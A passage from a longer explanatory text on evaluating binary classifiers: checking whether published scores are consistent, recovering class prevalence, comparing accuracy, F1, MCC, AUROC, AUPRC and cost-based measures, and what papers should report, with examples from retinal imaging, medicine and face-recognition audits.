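Papers often report three or four scores but leave out how many test cases were positive. The reader can usually work out the share of positives anyway, because all the scores are calculated from the same four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

### Recovering the prevalence

The earlier formula, accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity, also gives the prevalence when solved for π:

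π = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

Finley's scores were 0.9738 for specificity, 0.9661 for accuracy and 0.5490 for recall, so the prevalence π is (0.9738 − 0.9661)/(0.9738 − 0.5490), or 1.8%, which matches his 51 tornadoes in 2,803 forecasts. If the formula gives a prevalence below 0% or above 100%, the accuracy lies outside the range between recall and specificity, so the three scores cannot come from a single confusion matrix.

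Many papers report precision instead of specificity. Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012), in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, give a formula for that case:

π = precision × (1 − accuracy) / (precision + recall − 2 × precision × recall)

It also returns 1.8% for Finley.

### Rounding and averaging

Published scores are rounded, so the recovered prevalence is only approximate. If each score is off by at most ε, the error in π is at most about 2ε divided by the gap between specificity and recall:

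| Decimals reported | ε | Error in π, gap of 0.2 | Error in π, gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 0.005 | 5 points | No usable estimate |

These errors double if the authors cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. If recall equals specificity, the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

Averaging causes a different problem. In cross-validation, researchers split the data into parts called folds, test on each fold in turn and average the scores. The formula holds within each fold, but for the averages it holds only if the folds have the same class mix or the gap between recall and specificity doesn't vary with the mix. Suppose two folds of equal size both have a specificity of 0.9, but one has 10% positives and a recall of 0.6, and the other has 30% positives and a recall of 0.9. The average accuracy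 is 0.885 and the average recall is 0.75, so the formula gives a prevalence of 10% instead of the true 20%.

Folds are rarely that uneven. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* includes an example with five folds of about 300 cases, each with 100 or 101 positives. The average accuracy is 0.8290, recall 0.7391 and specificity 0.8741, and from these the formula gives the correct share of positives, 33.4%.

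### The black border around the retina

A photograph of the retina is a round image on a black rectangle. Researchers have written hundreds of programs to trace the blood vessels in these photographs, because changes in the vessels can be early signs of disease. Each program labels every pixel as vessel (the positive class) or non-vessel (the negative class). Most researchers test on DRIVE, a public dataset with a fixed set of 20 test images, so their scores should be comparable.

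Kovács and Fazekas (2021), in *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation*, showed that they mostly weren't. Some researchers scored only the pixels of the retina, while others scored the whole rectangle, including the black border, which makes up about 31% of it. Hardly any border pixels are vessels and a program can easily recognise them, so they count as true negatives. The effect is visible in the scores of a person who traced the vessels by hand, measured against a first person's tracing:

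| Pixels scored | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Prevalence from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina only | 0.9473 | 0.7760 | 0.9725 | 12.8% |
| Whole rectangle | 0.9636 | 0.7756 | 0.9818 | 8.8% |

Including the border pixels raises the accuracy of the same tracing by 1.6 points, while many authors in this field report gains of 0.1 points. A reader who knows the prevalence with and without the border can tell from the published scores which pixels a researcher scored, even if the paper doesn't mention it. The scores need at least three decimals, because with two the uncertainty is about 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point difference between the prevalences. Kovács and Fazekas therefore left out papers that reported only two decimals.

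They tested 100 papers, 90 of them found through searches and citations and ten chosen to represent recent work. For a single image with *p* vessel pixels and *n* other pixels, the reported scores must satisfy

−2ε(*p* + *n*) ≤ *n*(accuracy − specificity) + *p*(accuracy − recall) ≤ 2ε(*p* + *n*)

Accuracy times the total number of pixels should equal recall times the number of vessel pixels plus specificity times the number of other pixels, apart from rounding. On the first test image, the second person's tracing had an accuracy of 0.9492, a recall of 0.7965 and a specificity of 0.9722. The retina there has 29,412 vessel pixels and 194,965 others. With these counts, the two sides differ by 7, and rounding could account for up to 22. With the counts for the whole rectangle, 29,440 and 300,520, they differ by 2,416, and rounding could account for only 33. The scores must therefore come from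 the retina alone.

Most papers give only averages over the 20 images. For these papers, Kovács and Fazekas used an integer programming solver, a program that searches for whole numbers satisfying a set of conditions. It looked for counts of true positives and true negatives for each image that would together reproduce all three averages. If no such counts exist, the paper's researchers cannot have scored those pixels in the usual way.

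| Scores are consistent with | Papers with per-image scores | Papers with averages only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina only | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Whole rectangle | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Neither | 20 | 16 | 36 |

The last row is probably an undercount, because averages are easier to match. Of the 20 papers whose per-image scores fitted neither method, 15 would have fitted at least one on their averages alone. Descriptions in the text were not much help either, since only 29 papers stated which pixels they had scored, and the scores agreed with the statement in 15 of them.

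In 91 of the 100 papers, the comparison table ranked methods scored on different pixels. To make the scores comparable, Kovács and Fazekas converted those calculated over the whole rectangle to scores for the retina alone. A reader can do this roughly by hand. If there are no errors in the border, all the errors fall on the 69% of pixels inside the retina, so the error rate there is the published error rate divided by 0.69. For the human tracing, 0.0364/0.69 is 0.053, which gives an accuracy of 0.947 and matches the measured value. Kovács and Fazekas instead allowed for a few errors in the border, calculated the lowest and highest accuracy compatible with the published scores, and took the midpoint.

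These five methods show what the correction did:

| Published rank | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Prevalence from the formula | Consistent with | Corrected accuracy | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9898 | 0.8027 | 0.9980 | 4.2% | Neither | – | – |
| 4 | 0.9759 | 0.9649 | 0.9480 | 165% | Neither | – | – |
| 6 | 0.9706 | 0.8346 | 0.9836 | 8.7% | Whole rectangle | 0.9578 | 2 |
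| 30 | 0.9582 | 0.7996 | 0.9813 | 12.7% | Retina only | 0.9582 | 1 |
| 31 | 0.9581 | 0.7768 | 0.9759 | 8.9% | Whole rectangle | 0.9397 | 47 |

The methods in 30th and 31st place had almost the same published accuracy, but after the correction they ranked first and 47th out of 64. Across all 64, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.18. By the published scores, programs were a point ahead of the human tracer in 2007 and have since reached 98% to 99%. By the corrected scores, programs did not match the human until 2014, and the best one by 2021 was 1.1 points ahead.

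The corrected ranking is approximate. The conversion has an average error of about 0.001, as large as many reported gains, so the order of neighbouring methods is uncertain. The ranking also leaves out the 36 papers that fitted neither method, and at least two of the neural networks near the top had been tuned on the test images. The evidence for the main finding is much stronger, because the border effect is more than ten times as large as the conversion error.

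Destefanis and colleagues also cite this study for the figure that about 30% of 100 highly cited medical imaging papers contain inconsistent scores. The exact count is 36. All 100 papers are about retinal vessels, so the figure doesn't describe medical imaging in general.

### A general test

The same reasoning works for other scores, since the underlying counts have to be whole numbers. Kovács and Fazekas (2023) describe *mlscorecheck*, free software that does this checking. In their example, a test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the reported scores are a recall of 0.8100, an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 of 0.4894. The recall implies 81 true positives. The accuracy implies 931 correct answers out of 1,100, which leaves 850 true negatives. Those counts give the reported F1, so the three scores are consistent.

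If the reported accuracy had been 0.8474, the number of correct answers would have to be more than 932 but less than 932.3, which is impossible for a whole number. If the test set had 110 positives, a recall of 0.8100 would mean 89.1 true positives, which is also impossible. For larger test sets, the software tries every possible number of true positives and checks whether some number of true negatives fits all the scores. This method covers 20 measures. For scores averaged over folds, the software uses integer programming, as in the retina study, but handles only accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy.

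Fazekas and Kovács checked one of the preterm birth studies that had apparently used SMOTE before splitting the data. The study reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733, averaged over five folds. A reader can use the formula to calculate prevalence from these three scores. The result is 48.1%, compared with 12.7% in the original data. The study mentioned increasing the number of positives to 244, which with the 262 term births gives a prevalence of 48.2%.

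Uneven folds can distort the formula, so Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of distributing the original cases over five folds and found that none could have produced the reported scores. When they assumed 244 positives instead, they soon found a distribution that fit. The synthetic patients were therefore almost certainly in the test data.

An inconsistency found by the test is certain if the reader has the right counts and description of the experiment, but the test can miss errors. Fazekas and Kovács simulated 1,000 studies of this dataset that resampled before splitting. The test detected 71% of them when scores had four decimals, and fewer when scores had three or two.

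They also tried the test on the ten most cited papers from a survey on classifying photographs of skin lesions. They could not test three of them. Of the other seven, two had no inconsistencies and three had a few that looked like typing errors. In another, all 20 sets of scores were impossible for the stated test images. The last paper reported weighted recall, which equals accuracy, as sensitivity.

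The software has 17 test functions for binary classification, multiclass classification and regression, and it includes the class counts of ten public medical datasets, such as DRIVE and the preterm births data. The user has to supply the scores, the rounding and a description of the experiment, and a wrong description can lead to a false accusation. For example, scores averaged over folds may look inconsistent if the user assumes that they came from one pooled confusion matrix. When a paper doesn't explain how its scores were averaged, the user should test both possibilities.

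### DConfusion and software defects

Bowes and colleagues had built a similar tool earlier for software defect prediction. To compare studies that reported different measures, they converted the published scores of 601 models from 42 studies back into confusion matrices, and then described the technique in *DConfusion* (2014). Their matrices contain shares of the test set rather than counts, so the conversion doesn't require the size of the test set. They warned that averaging and rounding cause errors, and in one case they obtained a negative share of true negatives.

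Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, used the tool on 49 papers with 2,456 results:

| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1,479 | 60.2% |
| Inconsistent | 262 | 10.7% |
| Too little information to check | 715 | 29.1% |

Of the results that could be checked, 15% were inconsistent, and 16 papers contained at least one such result. Six more papers had only a statistical error, which was running many significance tests without correcting for the number of tests. In total, 22 of the 49 papers had errors.

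Fazekas and Kovács object that DConfusion can raise false alarms because it ignores averaging. But Shepperd and colleagues allowed for differences of up to 0.05 in the recalculated scores, far more than rounding to two decimals would cause, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 262. The sample is a bigger concern, because the papers came from an existing review of one kind of defect prediction and a single paper supplied 751 of the results.

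### Checking a paper that omits its class counts

Suppose a paper on detecting a disease from scans reports an accuracy of 0.925, a precision of 0.857 and a recall of 0.750 on 400 test scans, but not how many patients were ill.

1. **Find the dataset's counts.** The dataset's own web page or an earlier paper usually has them. Say that 20% of the scans in the dataset show the disease, so there should be about 80 in the test set. The formula with precision gives 0.857 × 0.075/(0.857 + 0.750 − 1.286), which is also 20%. A different answer would mean that the authors had changed the class mix or that a score is wrong.
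2. **Calculate the no-skill scores.** Always answering "healthy" is 80% accurate, and always answering "ill" has an F1 of 0.333. The classifier's F1 is 0.800, so it clearly beats both rules.
3. **Rebuild the confusion matrix.** A recall of 0.750 on 80 patients gives 60 true positives and 20 misses. A precision of 0.857 means that the classifier flagged 70 scans, 10 of them wrongly. The other 310 healthy scans are true negatives. The total of 370 correct answers agrees with the accuracy.
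4. **Recalculate precision at the real prevalence.** The false positive rate is 10/320, or 3.1%. If 2% of patients in a clinic have the disease, precision is 0.015/(0.015 + 0.0306), or 33%, instead of the published 86%.

The last figure is uncertain because it depends on only ten false alarms. The 95% interval for the false positive rate is 1.7% to 5.7%, which puts precision between 21% and 47%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in recall.

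A reader can sometimes work out a useful minimum for recall when a paper reports only accuracy and the size of each class. An accuracy of 0.925 on 400 scans, 80 of them from patients, means 30 errors. Even if all 30 were missed patients, the classifier found the other 50, so recall is at least 62.5%. If the test set had only 30 patients, the same accuracy would be compatible with a recall of zero.

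### What the checks can miss

Scores can be consistent and still badly inflated. The checks detect SMOTE applied before the split because it changes the number of test cases, but they can't detect most other leakage, which doesn't change those counts. For example, the 77.6% accuracy on the watermelon's EEG came from a genuine confusion matrix, as do scores inflated by duplicates or by a threshold chosen on the test set.

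The checks also cannot detect the selection of easy cases if the paper reports the counts after selection. For example, the scores for a malware test set that excludes ambiguous apps will still be consistent with the reported counts.

Inconsistent scores may have a harmless cause. Bowes and colleagues found contradictions in some of the papers they tested, and the papers' authors confirmed a typing error. Shepperd and colleagues could establish only that something was wrong with the 262 results they identified, and they planned to contact the researchers concerned. A reader who finds an inconsistency should also contact the researchers before drawing conclusions about the work.

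These checks don't work on a paper that reports only an AUROC, because many different sets of confusion matrices have the same area under the curve.

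## Which measure should replace accuracy?

Accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally. Each proposed replacement weights the two errors differently, although few papers state the weighting. Changing only the measure can therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

### Two classifiers under eight measures

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One classifier has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. Two simple rankings have almost exactly these areas. The first puts ten positives at the top and spreads the other ten evenly among the 1,500 highest-scoring negatives. The second spreads all 20 positives evenly among the 500 highest-scoring negatives.

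F1, MCC and balanced accuracy also need a threshold. Suppose classifier A flags its top 10 cases and classifier B its top 520, which gives each its best possible score on all three measures.

| Measure | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 75.2% | A |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.074 | A |
| MCC | 0.705 | 0.170 | A |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.0% | 87.5% | B |
| AUROC | 0.813 | 0.875 | B |
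| AUPRC | 0.514 | 0.038 | A |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | 50% | 5% | A |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 25% | 65% | 100% | B |

A is better for someone who can check only ten cases, but B is better for someone who has to find every positive, because it does so with 500 false alarms, compared with about 1,500 for A.

### Balanced accuracy, F1 and MCC

In this example, one more miss lowers recall by 1/20 and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/2,000. A miss therefore lowers balanced accuracy 100 times as much as a false alarm. In general, this ratio is the number of negatives per positive.

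The best argument for balanced accuracy is that any rule that ignores its input scores 0.5, whatever the class mix. *The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers* uses it on imbalanced test sets because it avoids inflated scores. However, balanced accuracy weighs misses against false alarms according to the dataset's class mix instead of the harm each error does. If positives became ten times rarer, each miss would count ten times as much, even though missing a case would do no more harm. Balanced accuracy can also be high when nearly all alarms are false, as with B, where 96% are.

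F1 suits searches, where nobody counts the irrelevant items that a program correctly left out. How it weighs misses against false alarms is less obvious. Flagging one more case raises F1 only if the chance that the case is positive is more than half the current F1. For A, that means a chance above one third, so a miss counts as much as two false alarms. For B, it means a chance above 3.7%, so a miss counts as much as 26 false alarms. Comparing the two F1 scores therefore applies a different standard to each classifier. When positives are common, F1 also rewards a rule that flags everything.

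MCC is high only if recall, specificity, precision and the share of negative predictions that are correct are all high. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, cite Chicco and Jurman's argument that this makes MCC more informative than accuracy or F1. MCC also doesn't depend on which class researchers call positive. If they swapped the labels, B's F1 would rise from 0.074 to 0.857, while its MCC would stay at 0.170.

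However, MCC falls as positives become rarer, as in Baygin and colleagues' calculation. A doctor or security team also can't tell from a correlation how many errors to expect.

### The case for AUPRC

For about twenty years, the usual advice has been to use AUPRC instead of AUROC when positives are rare. The best-known source is Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves (recall against the false positive rate) can give an overly optimistic picture under heavy imbalance. When there are many negatives, many extra false alarms barely change the false positive rate. Precision compares false alarms with true alarms, so it falls sharply.

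Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrated this with simulated classifiers. At the same threshold, one classifier had a precision of about 76% when there were as many negatives as positives and about 24% when there were ten times as many negatives, but its point on the ROC curve did not change. They also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8, and AUPRC was higher for the one that ranked far more positives near the top.

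They then re-tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC (0.106, against 0.054 for RNAmicro). Anyone who wanted to check only the most promising candidates in the laboratory would have had reason to rely on AUPRC.

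The advice is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it, and *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) repeats it without a citation.

### What AUPRC rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice is wrong. Their main theorem writes the two areas in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average over positives of (false positive rate)

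AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average over positives of (false positive rate / share of all cases flagged)

Either area can be calculated by setting the threshold at the score of each positive in turn and counting the negatives that score higher. AUROC divides this count by the number of all negatives, so each negative counted lowers it by the same amount at every threshold. AUPRC divides the count by the number of cases flagged at that threshold, so a negative counted near the top of the ranking, where few cases are flagged, lowers it much more than one counted further down.

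Correcting a single error shows how AUROC and AUPRC differ. Suppose a classifier ranks a negative just above a positive, and its developers swap the two. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, any such swap raises AUROC by 0.000025. The gain in AUPRC depends on where the swap happens. Moving a positive from second place to first raises AUPRC by 0.025, while moving the last positive from place 1,001 to place 1,000 raises it by 0.000001, about 25,000 times less.

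McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which errors matter, not on class imbalance alone. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the highest-scoring cases matter, as in choosing which molecules to test in a laboratory. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are a serious problem or when nobody knows yet how the classifier will be used.

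The theorem is sound, but the last recommendation is open to question because weighting all errors equally is not neutral. With 100 negatives per positive, a false positive rate of 10% means at least ten false positives for every true positive. Most of the area under the ROC curve then comes from thresholds that few people would use. Flores and colleagues also raise an older objection by the statistician David Hand, that the weight AUROC gives to a miss in effect depends on the model's own scores.

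Davis and Goadrich had already proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on a given test set, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank classifiers differently only when the classifiers' curves cross. The ROC curves for A and B cross at a false positive rate of about 15%.

### Does AUPRC favour some groups of people?

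McDermott and colleagues also worry about using AUPRC when prevalence differs between groups. If a disease is common in one group and rare in another, most of the highest scores will belong to the first group, and correcting errors in the first group raises AUPRC most. They prove this for a model whose scores are accurate probabilities for the low-prevalence group, in the limit as that group's prevalence approaches zero.

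They tested the idea on simulated data with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. At each step they made the change to the ranking that most improved the chosen measure. Choosing by AUPRC mostly helped the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Choosing by AUROC helped both groups. However, each group had only 100 or 200 cases, so the 1% group had about one or two positives.

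The evidence from real data is weaker. They trained models on four public datasets, divided people by sex and by race, and checked whether models with a higher overall AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than models with a higher overall AUROC did. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905 over eight comparisons) but was mild. This effect is a good reason to report results for each group, whichever measure a paper uses.

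### How the advice spread

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The other 122, or 29%, cited at least one paper that does.

The papers cited Davis and Goadrich 144 times, more than anyone else. Davis and Goadrich had recommended precision-recall *curves* for skewed data, but not the area under them for comparing models. A curve shows performance at every threshold, while the area reduces this to one number. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, add that the remark about over-optimism was an aside, with no experiment behind it.

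Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers on test sets with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive. AUROC stayed the same on average, while AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the no-skill score from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not make the results comparable, because the effect of the class mix depends on the classifier. They argue that the ROC curve does not hide information, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from recall and the false positive rate.

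That is true for a reader who has the curve and does the calculation, but a reader who sees only an AUROC of 0.95 cannot do it. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, sensibly uses both measures. It chooses between models by average precision, a common way of calculating AUPRC, and also reports AUROC. It warns readers not to compare average precision across datasets with different prevalence.

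### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Someone who knows the highest tolerable false positive rate can use recall at that rate instead of the whole ROC curve. This is the share of positives the classifier finds, and it doesn't change with prevalence. Richardson and colleagues recommend a related measure, the partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve below a chosen false positive rate.

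An advanced model for predicting which parts of an antibody touch their target had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for a simple baseline. Counting only false positive rates up to 10% widened the gap from 0.02 to 0.07, and the gap on AUPRC was 0.09. The advanced model's advantage was mostly near the top of the ranking.

The false positive limit for partial AUROC has to suit the task, and 10% is too high for rare events. Richardson and colleagues suggest that limit for a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, but it would allow nearly 10,000 false positives. Flores and colleagues recommend precision or recall among the top-ranked cases when only a fixed number can be tested. Precision here would be the share of the top 100 antibodies that are true positives.

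When recall is measured under a strict limit on the false positive rate, one unusual negative can change the result considerably, because a limit of 0.1% on 2,000 negatives allows only two false alarms.

### Putting a price on a miss

The most direct approach is to state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and add up the costs. The table does this for A and B, counting each false alarm as 1 and using whichever threshold is cheapest for each classifier:

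| Cost of a miss | A | B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 1,500 | 500 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

A is the better choice if a miss is less than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better if it is more than 50 times as bad. If a miss is at most 25 times as bad, B is no better than flagging nothing, despite its higher AUROC.

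Medical researchers express the same calculation as net benefit:

net benefit = true alarms / all cases − (false alarms / all cases) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which treatment seems worthwhile. Someone who would accept up to 50 false alarms to avoid one miss has a *t* of 1/51, or about 2%. A decision curve plots net benefit against *t*, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. The decision curves for A and B cross at 2%.

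Flores and colleagues show that accuracy is the special case in which a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, so *t* is 50%. Accuracy is the right measure if the two errors really are equally harmful and the test set has the real class mix. Otherwise, they recommend averaging the harm from errors over a range of plausible values of *t*.

The Brier score already does something similar. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). It equals the average loss from errors over all values of *t* from 0 to 1, if people treat the model's scores as probabilities. Medical statisticians have objected that this range includes absurd values, because any *t* above 50% implies that a false alarm is worse than a miss. Flores and colleagues answer by restricting the average to a range that users choose.

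They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, where doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women above a certain risk. Guidelines put that risk anywhere from 1.66% to 3%, which amounts to accepting between 59 and 32 unnecessary treatments to avoid one miss. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Model | AUROC | Brier score, all thresholds | Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
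| Logistic regression | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost trained for a 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The last model is clearly the worst over all thresholds but the best over those doctors use, where its score is 18% lower than the others' (lower is better). This is partly because Flores and colleagues trained it for a threshold in that range. All four models have AUROCs near 0.6, so none ranks women's risk well.

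Cost-based measures require somebody to say how bad each error is, and patients may reasonably disagree about that. Authors could also choose the range of costs that favors their own method, so they need to fix the range before they see the results. The predicted probabilities must also be well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases given a 10% risk turn out to be positive. Other measures avoid these difficulties only by leaving unstated how they weigh one kind of error against the other.

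### The same models, scored in 2026

Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, studied 17,018 patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in Brazil, 9.5% of whom needed kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis. They trained a model to predict which patients would need it and scored it at several cutoffs. Their recall and specificity also give the balanced accuracy:

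| Cutoff (predicted risk) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 37.2% | 53.9% | 0.439 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 89.0% | 70.1% | 44.9% | 0.547 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 86.5% | 83.7% | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Accuracy is highest at a cutoff of 50%, F1 at 20% and balanced accuracy at 10%. Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 10% avoids about 44 misses and adds about 89 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so this is worthwhile if a miss does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm.

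Ventura and colleagues conclude that a high AUROC can conceal poor detection of the rarer outcome, but their numbers support a narrower conclusion, that it can conceal an unsuitable cutoff. Recall was 37% because the cutoff was 50%. The model ranked patients well enough that a lower cutoff would find 84% of those who needed treatment. AUROC couldn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on a cutoff. They also describe the model's precision-recall curve for these patients as close to random, but flagging patients at random would give a precision of 9.5%, and the model's was 40% at the lowest cutoff.

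Liu and colleagues compared two models that sort cars into four classes of acceptability. A single decision tree was slightly more accurate than a random forest (91.7% against 90.4%), but it did much worse on log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers (3.00 against 0.34, where lower is better). Giving each class a probability of 25% every time would score 1.39, which is better than the tree's score.

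### What each measure is for

The last column of the next table shows how B's scores change if researchers add 18,000 negatives that are all very easy to recognise and leave B itself unchanged.

| Measure | Best use | B's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Errors that cost the same, with a realistic class mix | 75.2% → 97.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | Checking one threshold against blind guessing | 87.5% → 98.8% |
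| F1 | Searches where true negatives don't matter | 0.074 → 0.074 |
| MCC | Summarising a confusion matrix when both classes matter | 0.170 → 0.194 |
| AUROC | Comparing rankings across different class mixes | 0.875 → 0.988 |
| AUPRC | Comparing rankings on one dataset when the top cases matter most | 0.038 → 0.038 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | A known tolerance for false alarms | 5% → 40% |
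| Total cost, if a miss costs 100 false alarms | A decision with known costs | 500 → 500 |

Richardson and colleagues changed the negatives in the antibody data in two ways. When they added the easiest ones, AUROC rose and AUPRC didn't move. When they added or removed negatives at random, AUROC stayed the same and AUPRC changed. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from the difference between these two changes, because some researchers who reported that imbalance inflates AUROC had added easy negatives, which changed the difficulty as well as the class mix.

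Reporting both areas therefore helps a reader notice either kind of distortion. However, a test set whose positives are too easy can skew every measure in the table, because they all depend on how many positives the classifier finds.

The choice of sample can have a large effect on a program's scores. On Saito and Rehmsmeier's other test set, the microRNA program MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.992 and an AUPRC of 0.945. The negatives in that set were artificial, made by shuffling the building blocks of real microRNAs. On the set described above, whose negatives were plausible candidates from a worm's genome, its AUROC was 0.772 and its AUPRC was 0.106. Positives were rarer in the worm set, which explains part of the fall in AUPRC but none of the fall in AUROC. The positives also came from different species in the two sets, so the change in negatives may not be the only other cause of the lower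 scores.

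## What should a paper report, and do reporting rules work?

Readers who have the four counts behind a result can calculate accuracy, recall, precision, F1, MCC and balanced accuracy, and can weight each kind of error as they see fit. Printing the counts therefore makes the choice of a main measure less important. For example, a paper could correctly report 99.1% accuracy for a disease classifier that was tested on 10,000 people, found 60 of the 100 who were ill, missed the other 40 and raised 50 false alarms.

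### One result, reported in full

A fuller version of the same result could read:

> The test set consists of 10,000 people who came to one clinic for screening, in order of arrival. It leaves out 30 others because two doctors disagreed about their diagnosis. Of the 10,000, 100 (1.0%) had the disease. With a threshold fixed beforehand on separate validation data, the classifier found 60 and missed 40, a recall of 60% (95% interval 50% to 69%). It raised 50 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people, a specificity of 99.5%. Precision was 54.5% (45% to 64%), F1 0.57 and balanced accuracy 79.7%. Accuracy was 99.1%, against 99.0% for calling everybody healthy. The classifier is meant for screening the general population, where about 0.1% of people have the disease and its precision would be about 11%.

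Each item guards against a different misreading:

| Item | What a reader might otherwise believe |
|---|---|
| Class counts | The 10,000 cases include plenty of positives |
| Results for each class | The classifier is about as good on ill people as on healthy ones |
| No-skill accuracy | 99.1% is a great achievement |
| Intervals | Recall is 60%, and not 52% or 67% |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | The same threshold would do as well on new cases |
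| Selection and exclusions | The test cases are all the cases that came in |
| Intended population | Half of all alarms will be right wherever people use the classifier |

The classifier makes 90 errors, and the rule that calls everybody healthy makes 100. The classifier's lead comes from raising 60 true alarms and 50 false ones. If each alarm were equally likely to be true or false, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time, so the test does not establish that the classifier is more accurate than the rule. The test does show that the classifier has learned something, because 110 alarms issued at random would find about one ill person.

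Even a few exclusions can matter. The 30 people with a disputed diagnosis are only 0.3% of everyone who came in, but if all 30 were ill, recall on the full group could be anywhere from 46% (if the classifier missed them all) to 69% (if it found them all). Including them could hardly change accuracy, so a paper that reports only accuracy has little reason to mention them.

The last item depends on the others. Among 100,000 people from the general population, 100 would be ill, and the classifier would find 60 of them and raise about 505 false alarms. Precision would be 7% at the unfavourable ends of the intervals for recall and the false positive rate, and 15% at the favourable ends. Both figures assume the ill people at the clinic are no easier to recognise than those in the general population.

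With more than two classes, reporting results for each class also reveals errors that grouping classes together can hide. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives an example with triangles and two kinds of circle. A classifier has good accuracy when it only has to separate triangles from circles, but scores for each class show that it cannot tell the two kinds of circle apart.

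### Results for each group: Gender Shades

A single score can also hide differences between groups other than the classes. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial software that classified people in photographs as men or women. They suspected that the usual test sets had too few dark-skinned people to reveal a problem. In Adience, a standard benchmark, 86% of the faces were light-skinned.

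They built a new benchmark from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and divided it into four groups by skin type and gender. Then they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the share of people whose gender the software got wrong:

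| Group | Share of new benchmark | Share of Adience | Microsoft, first audit | Microsoft, 2018 | IBM, first audit | IBM, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 44.6% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 41.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
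| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 0.5% | 12.1% | 4.4% |

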